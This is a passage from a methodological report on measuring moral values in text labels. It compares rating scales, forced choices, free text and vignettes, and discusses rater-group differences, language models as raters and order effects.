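| Noise | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus route | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Library | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Ratings for care correlate at .94 with ratings for both fairness and authority, and ratings for fairness and authority correlate at .79. Every pair of wins columns correlates at −.50. The library letter appeals to care more strongly than the other two letters do, but it has the fewest care wins because it appeals to fairness and authority even more strongly.

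The negative correlations arise because the scores for *k* values always sum to the same total, so the total has no variance. When the values have equal variances and equal correlations *r* with each other, this requires 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r* = 0, so *r* = −1/(*k* − 1). That is −1 for two values, −.50 for three and −.25 for five. If ratings of three values have equal variances and all correlate at .90, subtracting each text's average produces scores that correlate at −.50. The result would be the same if the ratings had correlated at .10.

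Ipsative scores can create false evidence of discriminant validity. Suppose raters score little except heat, so their care, fairness and authority ratings correlate at .90. A sceptic would reject the labels because of those correlations. If the same raters choose between values instead, heat cancels out because it favours every value in the text equally, and whatever small preferences remain produce correlations of −.50. A reader who expects distinct values to have low correlations would take this as support for the labels. Asking for the single main value of each text, as Chetvergov and colleagues did with Russian texts, also produces ipsative scores.

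Personality researchers have long used tests that ask people to choose between equally attractive options, because these make it harder for people to flatter themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) matched options in this way for language models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each of 100 personality statements would be in an adult, and their average ratings correlated at .993. Part of that agreement could come from mistaken ideas the two models share.

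*A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) contrasts traditional forced-choice scoring, which makes the scores depend on one another, with item response models, which estimate the trait levels that best explain a person's choices. These models can reduce that dependence, but they need suitable sets of options and rely on assumptions about how people choose. An easier precaution is to collect separate ratings as well. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), language models playing characters with different personalities chose one of three ways to manage emotion. The researchers then had the models rate each strategy from 1 to 5, and every significant correlation with personality kept its direction. Highly conscientious characters chose to express genuine feeling less often and also rated that strategy lower (a correlation of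 −.52). The forced choice therefore had not created that negative correlation, but a test on personality and emotion is only modest evidence that the same holds for moral values.

### Free text

The simplest score for free text is the share of the four writers who, in the coder's judgement, mention the value. If three of the four mention care, the text's care score is .75.

The main advantage of free text is that the question does not name the values, so writers can't say that a letter appeals to fairness merely because a form asked about fairness. The main weakness is that people with one sentence to write mention only what struck them most. Suppose that a letter appeals equally to care and fairness, and three writers mention care while one mentions fairness. Its fairness score is .25, while a letter that makes the same appeal to fairness and no other appeal might score 1. Because the two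 values compete for space in the answer, their correlation is pushed down, much as it is when people must choose between values, though less completely. The team can reduce this effect by following up with "Anything else?" or by asking separate writers about separate values, though the second solution gives up some of the advantage of not naming them.

The coder strongly influences the scores. If the coder files every "they deserve better" under fairness, this habit affects all four writers' sentences, so averaging cannot remove it. A second coder working from separately written instructions would show how much the scores depend on such habits. In the constructed example, the coder should also mark values as present or absent, because scoring the sentences from 1 to 7 would bring back the rating scale, which the team chose free text to avoid. A coder who uses the rating form's definitions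 of care and fairness also shares any faults in those definitions with the rating group.

Studies disagree on whether free text gets better answers from language models than closed questions do. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which models' survey answers became closer to random choice after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another study it cites, models matched a culture's values more closely without a fixed list of answers, and a third found fairly consistent results in both formats. In a spot check of six free-text answers from GPT-4, five took a balanced position, which a forced choice could not have recorded.

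*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The study gave models short stories about moral violations in several languages and compared their verdicts with published wrongness ratings from English-speaking people. When models answered in free sentences, their verdicts correlated with the human ratings at .63 on average, and this held when the question was changed from a plain to a negative form (along the lines of "Isn't this wrong?"). When the researchers instead read the verdict from the probabilities of preset answer words such as yes and no, the same change lowered the correlation from .60 to .25. The two formats therefore looked almost the same under the plain question. The free-sentence verdicts were much less sensitive to wording, but the study only compared rankings with one set of human norms, so it cannot show that those verdicts were right.

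### Vignettes

A *vignette* is a short description of a concrete act or situation, which raters judge, usually by saying how wrong the act is or which value it violates. If the units are vignettes, a vignette's care score is the share of raters who name care as the reason the act is wrong. If the units are people, a person's care score is usually the average wrongness they assign to care violations. The constructed team could reduce each dispute to a line, such as "A council closes the only clinic near a care home", and ask raters which values the act violates. Raters should be able to name several, because otherwise the shares would sum to 100% and become ipsative.

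The best-known set is the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 132 descriptions of 14 to 17 words that begin "You see…". Most describe a violation of one of the five foundations, but some describe acts that restrict somebody's liberty, and a few describe acts that are odd but harmless. About 30 people rated each vignette and named the main reason the act was wrong. The set includes only vignettes for which at least 60% named the intended foundation and no other foundation reached 20%.

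Even with this careful procedure, vignettes contain incidental details. When the creators analysed which vignettes people rated alike, four fairness vignettes partly grouped with the authority vignettes, and three of those four involved children or students deceiving somebody in charge. A pupil who cheats is both being unfair and defying a teacher, and readers are likely to notice both. Using several vignettes per value, in different settings, makes it less likely that one such detail determines the score.

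The other problem is that a wrongness rating combines the importance of a value with the seriousness of the particular offence. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters gave the loyalty vignettes an average wrongness of 2.0 and the sanctity vignettes 2.8. People may care more about sanctity than loyalty, or the sanctity vignettes may describe more serious offences. A researcher who wants to rank the values has to separate the two.

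### Sanctity in concrete acts and in abstract statements

In two survey experiments in February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed pairs of vignettes to 1,598 people in the UK and 2,375 in the US. The pairs came from 74 lightly edited Moral Foundations Vignettes: 26 on care, 14 on authority, 13 on loyalty, 12 on fairness and 9 on sanctity. For each of six random pairs, respondents chose the act that was more wrong or answered that the two were about the same. This produced 9,472 comparisons in the UK and 14,063 in the US.

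In April 2023 YouGov had 2,321 Americans make 13,926 pairwise comparisons using the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Half of them compared general moral opinions and chose the one they agreed with more, while the other half compared abstract considerations and chose the one more relevant to their moral thinking.

The researchers analysed both experiments with a Bradley-Terry model that allowed for ties. They split each vignette's score into its foundation's average and the vignette's deviation from that average, to measure how much the foundation explains. In both the UK and the US, respondents judged violations of care, fairness and sanctity to be worse on average than violations of authority and loyalty. Among the questionnaire items, care and fairness again ranked highest, but sanctity ranked below them with authority and loyalty. The foundations explained 38% of the variation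 in the vignettes' severity in the UK, 31% in the US, and 30% of the variation among questionnaire items, so about two-thirds of the variation was among items within the same foundation.

The two kinds of item also gave different results when left-wing and right-wing respondents were compared. The two groups' rankings of the vignettes correlated at .94 in the UK and .91 in the US, but their rankings of the questionnaire items correlated at only .37. Between Americans who called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative, the correlations were .82 for the vignettes and .05 for the questionnaire (interval −.43 to .54). A researcher would conclude from the questionnaire alone that the two sides have different moral priorities, but from the vignettes alone that they mostly agree.

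The researchers offered two explanations for the change in sanctity's rank. People who reflect on their principles may think that purity matters little to them, yet still object strongly to a concrete degrading act. Alternatively, the vignettes may depict more severe violations of sanctity, relative to the full range of possible violations, than they do for other foundations. The experiments can't show which explanation is right. Both used paired comparisons, but the abstractness of the items, their content and the wording of the question all changed together. An earlier survey had people rate the vignettes one at a time and produced a similar order, so pairing alone is an unlikely cause. But that survey used the same sanctity vignettes, so it can't show whether they are unusually severe.

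New vignettes could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could collect violations of each foundation that ordinary people report having seen in the past month and randomly select vignettes from them. If sanctity still ranked with care and fairness, unusually severe examples would no longer be a good explanation. Researchers could also write an abstract statement for each vignette at the same level of severity ("it is wrong to urinate in a public pool" instead of "purity matters") and use the same question for both. Sanctity would then rank lower in the abstract version only if abstractness were responsible. The designers doubted that anyone could define the full population of violations, so the first approach would be approximate. But there are only nine sanctity vignettes, so even a modest number of new ones would be informative.

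### How far unstable judgments can agree

Inconsistent answers within one format limit how well it can agree with another. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured the consistency of repeated choices about kidney transplants. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependants and their time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs a session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. After removing people who gave too few answers, the researchers had 19 participants in a small study and 52 in a larger one.

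Stability was the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice, so it runs from 50% to 100%. In the larger study, stability was at least 99% for three pairs with an obvious answer, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% for three pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time. Given how much stability varied between people, these averages imply that two answers by the same person to the same divisive pair would match only about 80% of the time.

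Haste does not seem to be the reason, since the answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average. Difficulty explains more. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant in which a patient's score is a weighted sum of features, so that

log-odds of choosing A = Σ weight × (A's feature − B's feature)

On the difficult pairs, the closer the two patients' scores were for a participant, the more often that participant wavered (a rank correlation of .54 between the gap and stability).

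They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models trained on two sessions from the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. Models of a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%, so more than half of the disagreement within a person could come from fitting models to limited data. The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might be more or less consistent.

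In a multitrait-multimethod study, unstable answers limit how strongly scores from two formats can correlate. If choice scores have a reliability of .70 and free-text scores .60, the standard correction for reliability puts the limit at .65 (the square root of .70 × .60), even if both formats measure care and nothing else. A team that found .55 might blame the formats when most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is noise. This limit matters less when the units are texts, because the team averages over raters, and a rater who wavers between two nearly equal texts barely changes either score. When the units are people, there is no one else to average over, so only repeated questions will help.

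*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which continued the kidney research using the same repeated-pairs design, points out that the right response to changed answers depends on why they changed. Averaging over sessions makes sense if people are wavering, but if they have changed their minds, the average describes a view they no longer hold.

Noise can also make two formats produce different totals when people's preferences are the same in both. Suppose that 60 people slightly prefer option A and 40 strongly prefer option B. If they state precisely how much each option is worth to them, 60% favour A. If they choose quickly, those with a slight preference may pick A only 60% of the time while the others always pick B, so A gets 36%. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) analysed this problem for choices between gambles. Across 323 earlier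 experiments, only about 20% gave results that were statistically incompatible with stable preferences under the strongest assumptions considered. Stricter tests were possible where the same people had both made choices and stated values, and these rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. They found no overall tendency for people to be more cautious when choosing than when stating values, although economists have long believed that there is one. Data linked in this way are evidently much more informative than overall percentages. A labelling team that applies every format to the same texts can link its data by comparing the formats text by text.

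### Conflict that a choice cannot record

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that some apparent noise is conflict within one person. In their model a person has several priorities, such as saving the most life-years and protecting people with dependants, and each may favour option A or option B. The model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If both totals are low, the person is indifferent, and if both are high, the person is in conflict.

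If the evidence is .45 for A and .40 for B in one pair, and .05 for A and 0 for B in another, the difference is .05 in both. A Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so it predicts the same near coin-flip for each pair, even though the first decision is agonising and the second hardly matters. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are the special case of their model in which indifference and conflict never occur and each decision can be judged in isolation.

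Some evidence that conflict is common comes from 20 coded interviews in the kidney research, in which each participant talked through three choices. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard, and eight did so on two or more choices. Hesitation in speech is weak evidence about a person's underlying priorities, but it suggests that a quick click would have hidden some indecision.

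Their simulations measured the error introduced by forcing undecided people to choose. The simulated people resolved indecision by flipping a coin, following their top priority or favouring the option most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake on average, though the worst single decision lost 17% to 39%. That average loss might be acceptable in a system for allocating kidneys, but errors in the weights matter more to a researcher who wants to know how much a person cares about fairness, because the weights are the result.

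Letting the simulated people report indecision greatly reduced error. In one typical setting, the error after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, on a scale with a maximum of 2. A single "can't decide" button worked about as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference. The simulations assume that people report indecision honestly, but the researchers acknowledge that real people might press the button to save effort.

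Their other objection is harder to address because some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. A person who wants kidneys to go to different groups in fair proportions can't say who should get one kidney without knowing who got the others. Flanigan and Si prove that in extreme cases no number of separate pairwise choices can reveal how much weight a person gives such a priority. Their examples are equality, proportionality and equal treatment, all of which people commonly call fairness. Pairwise choices may therefore understate a person's concern for fairness, and a low correlation with a questionnaire's fairness score would then reflect a flaw in the pairwise method. The problem is smaller for text labels, because the answer to "which letter appeals more to fairness?" doesn't depend on letters outside the pair.

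The range of options also affects which values people seem to hold, since someone who picks justice over loyalty when those are the only choices may have wanted neither. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to 307 two-option dilemmas. People chose one of the new options about 60% of the time. In the dilemmas about personal conflicts, the share of their choices that expressed wisdom rose by 5.8 percentage points, while justice fell by 3.7 and truthfulness by 3.5. A language model assigned the values to the options, so the exact figures depend on its labels.

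The table below lists each format's score, typical distortion and most useful check, with separate rows for choices between texts and choices between values.

| Format | Score | Typical distortion | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Average of the raters' standardised ratings | Halo, acquiescence, uneven use of extremes | Ask about the value and its opposite; include heated texts that lack the value |
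| Choice between two texts | Bradley-Terry score for each value | Hidden ties that heat or chance decides | Offer "about the same"; compare predicted and observed choices |
| Choice between two values in one text | Number of wins for each value | Ipsative scores, with negative correlations between values | Have raters score each value separately on a sample of texts |
| Free text | Share of writers whose sentences mention the value | Omission; the coder's own codebook | Ask "Anything else?"; use a second coder with separate instructions |
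| Vignette | Share of raters who name the value, or a person's average wrongness rating for that value | Incidental detail; differences in severity | Use many vignettes per value, matched or sampled for severity |

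## Deciding whether a difference between rater groups is method or substance

The type of rater is part of the method, just as the response format is, because raters bring different knowledge to the same text. Trained experts, for example, know the project's definitions. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for moralizing language, five annotators judged the same 150 texts using the same instructions. Two student assistants with a few months' experience marked 23–24% of them as moralizing, while three experts averaged 38%. The researchers think the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than the project's definition.

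Crowdworkers bring an everyday understanding to the task and can be recruited in large numbers. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which compares language models' moral labels with people's, uses labels from 654 crowdworkers for news passages, but only 23 trained annotators for tweets and six for Reddit comments. Members of an affected group may notice things that outsiders miss. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) had 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers label YouTube comments about celebrities in controversies. The study recruited people with an interest in the subject, so the pool is demographically unbalanced, and a difference between activists and students could come from something other than activism.

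Only the author of a text knows what it was meant to do, so other readers have to infer it. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) advises coders to balance inferences about the author's intention against the literal wording. If the woman who wrote to the council about the clinic says she was demanding equal treatment, but every reader sees an appeal to care, neither has to be wrong. Her label describes her intention and theirs the letter's effect, and the team has to decide which to measure.

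### Interchangeable and structurally different raters

Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data*, argue that the type of method should determine the statistical analysis. *Interchangeable* methods are drawn at random from a set of equivalent methods. *Structurally different* methods are fixed and cannot replace one another. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) gives the example of rating a professor's teaching, where randomly chosen students are interchangeable raters, but the professor and the head of department are structurally different ones.

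Most of this research concerns people who rate other people. *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire* treats mothers, fathers and teachers as structurally different because each sees a partly different side of a child. Labellers, apart from the author, all have equal access to the text. They can still differ structurally in standpoint. For example, a tenant and a housing officer bring different experience to a letter about repairs.

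In the constructed example, the four people who use the rating scale come from one pool and are interchangeable, so the team can average their scores, treat their disagreements as sampling error and expect a fifth rater to add precision. Suppose the team now deliberately recruits tenants and council staff. The two groups are structurally different, but the people within each group are interchangeable, a combination that Eid and colleagues also cover. The team should average within each group and keep the two averages in separate columns, because an overall average would depend on how many people it recruited from each group. If tenants rate a letter 6 for authority and staff rate it 2, the overall average is 3 with ten tenants and thirty staff, but 5 with thirty tenants and ten staff.

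For structurally different methods, Eid and colleagues recommend choosing one as the reference and describing the others by how they depart from it. If staff are the reference, "authority" means authority as staff see it, and whatever is distinctive in the tenants' reading counts as a method effect. Choosing tenants as the reference reverses this. The choice is easy to defend when one rater is better placed to know, as an author is about their own intention. Otherwise it is partly a judgement about whose reading should define the value, and a method effect doesn't show that the non-reference group is biased.

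A team can also test whether raters are interchangeable by fitting a model in which ratings from every type of rater relate to the trait in the same way and have the same average level. *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* applied this test to ratings by mothers, fathers and teachers, and the model did not fit, partly because the average levels differed.

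Agreement between structurally different raters can also depend heavily on the trait. In *What Do Teachers Think About Their Students’ Inclusion?*, teachers' ratings and pupils' self-ratings correlated at .58 to .63 on academic self-concept, after correction for measurement error, but only at .14 to .32 on social inclusion. Teachers see the schoolwork and probably much less of the friendships. Campbell and Fiske reported a worse case, in which officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 traits. Only one trait's ratings correlated more strongly between the two sources than ratings that shared neither trait nor source, and that correlation was only .29. Campbell and Fiske counted this as a failure of validity, but low agreement between such different raters might also mean that they see different things.

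### Bias to remove or disagreement to keep

Many researchers treat differences among raters as a distortion to remove. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a model from educational testing, the Rasch model, to ratings of hate speech. For two neighbouring answers on a rating scale, *k* − 1 and *k*,

log-odds of choosing *k* over *k* − 1 = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the survey question, α is the rater's severity and τₖ is the threshold for answer *k*. Once the analyst has estimated α, a strict rater's answers no longer lower the scores of the comments that rater happened to get.

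The model gives each rater a single severity for all questions, so the correction works only if each rater is equally strict on every question. Suppose that staff are stricter than tenants about authority, by 0.9 on the model's scale, and equally strict about care and fairness. A model that covers all three values estimates the staff's severity as about 0.3 higher than the tenants'. Correcting for this leaves a difference of 0.6 on authority and creates differences of 0.3 in the opposite direction on care and fairness. If the team fits a separate model for each value, the correction removes the differences completely, including the groups' disagreement about authority.

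Other researchers want to keep that disagreement. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* argues that low consensus among trained coders may mean the link between a text and a foundation is weak, conditional or illusory, and that training coders to agree only hides this. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) trained its annotators to be consistent but encouraged them not to ignore their own beliefs for the sake of agreement.

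Whether a difference between rater groups is method or substance depends partly on what the labels are for. Campbell and Fiske noted that acquiescence can be a nuisance to one tester and the trait another wants to measure, and the same applies to differences between groups of raters. Someone studying how angry letters are received on a housing estate needs the tenants' labels, and a difference from the staff's labels is part of the finding. But knowing the purpose doesn't establish what caused the difference. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons one rater's labels may differ from another's. One is a stable tendency that the rater carries from text to text, such as strictness or carelessness. The other is the rater's own view of the correct label for a particular text. A team that wants to preserve moral disagreement has no reason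 to preserve differences caused by carelessness.

### Comparing the difference across values and formats

If two groups disagree about a value, the difference should be specific to that value and appear in every format. If the groups instead use one format differently, the difference should appear for all the values in that format and largely vanish in the others.

The comparison needs a quantity that every format can measure. Choices between texts only place texts relative to one another, so they can show whether tenants place particular letters higher than staff do, but not whether tenants see more authority in every letter. In this constructed example, 40 of the 200 letters quote a regulation. Two pairs of groups score all 200 letters, with twenty people per group in each format, and the team standardises the scores within each group and format. The entries give the difference between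 the average scores of the two groups in a pair for the 40 letters, in standard deviations.

| Groups | Value | Rating scale | Choice between texts | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants minus staff | Care | .04 | −.06 | .02 |
| | Fairness | −.05 | .03 | −.08 |
| | Authority | .62 | .55 | .48 |
| Students minus retired volunteers | Care | .57 | .03 | −.05 |
| | Fairness | .61 | −.04 | .06 |
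| | Authority | .55 | .07 | .01 |

Tenants read a quoted regulation as an assertion of authority, while staff read it as information, so the team should keep both sets of authority scores. The students rate these letters high on every value, but only on the rating scale, perhaps because the letters look well documented and a high number seems the natural reward. The team can correct those ratings or rely on the other two formats without losing any evidence of moral disagreement.

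The number of raters limits this test more than the number of texts. If individuals' average placements of the 40 letters have a standard deviation of 0.4 within each group, the difference between two groups of twenty has a standard error of about .13. With four people per group, the standard error is .28, and the estimated difference could be .5 even if the true difference were zero.

The test can also mislead if the tenants take "authority" to mean "the authorities". The difference will then be specific to one value and appear on both the scale and the choice task, though the groups disagree only about a word. Free text is the best safeguard because its question does not name the value. A difference on every value in every format is harder to interpret, because one group may see more moral content in the letters or may have a lower threshold for mentioning it. If the difference appears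 on one value in one format, the team should first check how it worded that question.

Published comparisons usually cover only part of the test. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), differences between world regions in what people found offensive were mediated by differences in their concern for care and purity, two of the six moral foundations measured. A substantive difference should be tied to specific values in this way. People who scored higher on care than others in their country also gave higher offensiveness ratings, but a country's average care score had no clear effect (*p* = .087). The evidence therefore supports an explanation based on individual differences more than one based on national culture.

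The companion dataset *D3CODE* (2024) shows the opposite pattern. Its researchers grouped annotators by their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. One group, mainly from India's cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries, agreed most with every foundation. Another, mainly from western Europe, Oceania and the Chinese cultural sphere, agreed least with most of them. The first group may have broader moral concerns, or its members may agree more readily with any statement. Reverse-worded statements could help separate these explanations.

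*P1SCO* (2026) shows how to separate how many labels annotators assign from which labels they choose. Its annotators marked social media texts for dimensions such as trust, power and conflict. Men assigned more labels per text than women, so the researchers compared the two groups' choices of label given the total number assigned. The groups still differed, clearly on Reddit and YouTube (*p* < .001 for both) and less clearly on Instagram (*p* = .033). However, fixing the total makes the label counts ipsative, so they can't show whether men see more of a quality in absolute terms.

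Raters can also review their own labels, which helps to separate disagreement from error. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. Two months later, the same annotators judged the pooled answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it now rejected it, and as a possible difference of interpretation if that annotator stood by it and others did not. Tenants and staff could review their authority labels in the same way. Labels that both groups still defend after two months are unlikely to be slips, though they may still come from a misunderstanding.

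### How much annotators' characteristics explain

Most recent studies find that differences between rater groups are real but small. If they were large, the choice of which groups to recruit would matter much more. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which many people judged the same texts. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people who had judged the same text, and in two of the datasets the maximum was below 3%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was 63–71%. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), where people labelled election-related posts, area of residence was also only weakly associated with the labels (about .08 to .15 on a scale from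 0 to 1).

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, attribute at most about 8% of the variance in labels of sexist tweets to demographics. This percentage can't be compared with those of Wang and colleagues, because the total variance here also includes variation among the tweets.

A group difference can matter even if it explains only a small share of the variance. Suppose that two equally large groups account for 4% of the variation in ratings of a text. Their averages then differ by 0.4 standard deviations. A random member of the stricter group would give a stricter rating than a random member of the other group only about 61% of the time, so group membership is a very weak predictor of an individual's rating. But with 100 raters from each group, the difference between the averages is almost three times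 its standard error. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that information about annotators' backgrounds barely improved models' predictions of individual labels but noticeably improved their predictions of averages over people, in which individual quirks cancel out.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language. Their models gave every annotator and every text its own baseline, and allowed annotators' characteristics to matter for some texts and not others. In two of the datasets, no characteristic had a reliable effect by itself, but some did in combination with features of the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Such patterns may not hold for new raters. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of D3CODE into two random halves, only about half of the reliable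 effects appeared in both. Concern for care was the only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves.

In the fourth dataset, the best predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator was happy to see the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These questions nearly repeat the toxicity question. The same person answered all three about the same comment, so part of the association is probably shared method variance.

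A demographic characteristic may also appear to matter because it helps a model recognise individual annotators. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some studies report better predictions from demographics than from text alone, but do not check for this by comparing them with a model that knows only which annotator gave which label. A team should therefore choose groups for a stated reason, such as the tenants' experience of the rules in question, and should not expect a standard list of demographic categories to reveal moral disagreement.

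### Language models as raters

Repeated runs of one model differ only in the randomness of sampling, so they are not independent raters. Averaging them is like asking one person the same question many times, as Sunkavalli found with repeated calls.

Using different models helps less than you would expect from their number, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

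The cost of shared errors can be expressed as an effective number of raters. If *k* raters' errors correlate at *r* on average,

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted disagreement with the majority of 100 people as an error. The errors correlated at .39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2, independent raters. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Different prompts and a higher temperature (more random sampling) made almost no difference.

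Kohli estimated that a human panel would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 raters. The estimate comes from drawing ten labels per text at random from 100 people's pooled answers, which treats them as interchangeable. A real panel whose members repeat their own habits from text to text could do worse, so the human advantage is less certain than the model result.

Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models' errors correlated at only .07 with those of small open-weight models, and adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's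 majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three models above (91.5% against 93.3%), so accuracy matters as well as independence.

Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made up of five small models each asked in two formats, and was about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation between errors was .19 higher for the same model in two formats than for different models on one dataset, but .08 lower on another. Using one model in two formats can therefore make errors correlate across methods that a multitrait-multimethod study needs to keep separate, which would inflate the apparent validity of its labels. The strength of this correlation has to be measured for each task.

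These studies could count errors because they had reference answers. Value labels have no agreed answer, so a team can only measure how models differ from people, and the result depends on which people they choose. In *The Moralization Corpus*, the models' labels were closer to the students' than to the experts'. A model that matched the students would have looked valid but missed many of the cases the experts found.

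Asking a model to answer as a tenant is no substitute for asking tenants. Mohammadi and colleagues found that such persona prompts often failed to improve agreement with human labels and sometimes reduced it. Wang and colleagues had more success predicting group averages when models reasoned explicitly about an annotator's background. But a model's assumptions about how tenants think would probably affect its answers in every format, so a consistent difference between simulated tenants and simulated staff could come from a stereotype. Lin (2027) argues more broadly in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a scale validated for people does not stay valid when a model answers it, because changing the respondent changes what the score could mean.

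The human comparison therefore has to include people from each group whose reading matters, with different people in each format and enough of them per text for stable averages. The team can compare three correlations for care: the model's ratings with its own free-text labels, people's ratings with other people's free-text labels, and the model's ratings with people's free-text labels. In a constructed case, the first is .75 and the other two are about .45. A model's answers may be less noisy than a small panel's, so the team can correct the correlations for reliability. Most of any remaining gap would come from the model's own habits. The team should repeat the comparison for tenants and staff separately, because a model may reproduce one group's reading of authority well and the other's hardly at all.

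## Detecting order, wording and layout effects that raters share

Recruiting varied raters does not protect a study from order, wording and layout effects if all of them read the texts in the same order, answer the same question wording and use the same screen layout. These features then affect every rater's label for a given text in the same way, which makes the raters agree.

### What a fixed order adds to agreement

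Suppose the four raters who use the scale in the constructed example all work through the same file, in which a mild letter about school meals comes right after the furious one about parking. By comparison, the writer of the mild letter seems to be asking for very little, and all four raters give it a 3 for care. After a dull letter about bin collections, they might have given it a 5. This is a *context effect*, a change in the judgment of one item caused by the items around it. It belongs to the method term in the score model.

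In this constructed case, each rater's care scores have a variance of 1 across the texts. Care content accounts for .40 of it, context for .20 and the rater's own noise for .40, and the three are unrelated. Two raters who share an order share both content and context:

one fixed order: correlation = .40 + .20 = .60

If each rater gets a separate random order, context still makes up .20 of the variance in each set of scores. But the school meals letter now follows the parking letter for one rater and the bin letter for another, so the two context effects are unrelated and drop out:

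separate random orders: correlation = .40

Agreement falls by a third, yet each rater's labels measure care exactly as well as before. The averages over raters do change:

| | One fixed order | Separate random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | .60 | .40 |
| One rater's correlation with care content | .63 | .63 |
| Agreement between two panels of four | .86 | .73 |
| A four-rater average's correlation with care content | .76 | .85 |

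Averaging across raters cancels context effects only if the effects differ from rater to rater. A fixed order exposes all raters to the same order effects, so a project that chose its procedure by rater agreement would choose the fixed order and get worse labels.

Neighbouring letters can also distort other parts of a multitrait-multimethod study. If the rating form and the free-text task use the same file, and neighbouring letters have the same effect in both, the correlation between the two formats also rises from .40 to .60, and a reader would mistake the extra .20 for evidence of validity. Neighbouring letters can also raise the correlation between values, since a furious letter next to a mild one probably lowers both the care and fairness scores of the mild letter.

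Randomising the order of the letters does not remove effects caused by the question's wording. Suppose the form asks how strongly each letter "cries out for care", and this phrase leads every rater to score furious letters a little higher than calm ones, wherever they come in the file. Because the raters share this effect, it counts as agreement. Giving a second wording to other raters can expose the problem. If the second wording does not favour furious letters, raters with different wordings will agree less than raters with the same one.

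### Order and wording in people's moral judgments

Psychologists have studied these effects mostly with dilemmas about life and death. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half their participants problems phrased in terms of killing and the other half the same problems phrased in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced the answers, even though the problems had identical outcomes. In a second study, changing the order of the dilemmas affected the answers when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but had no major effect in two other series.

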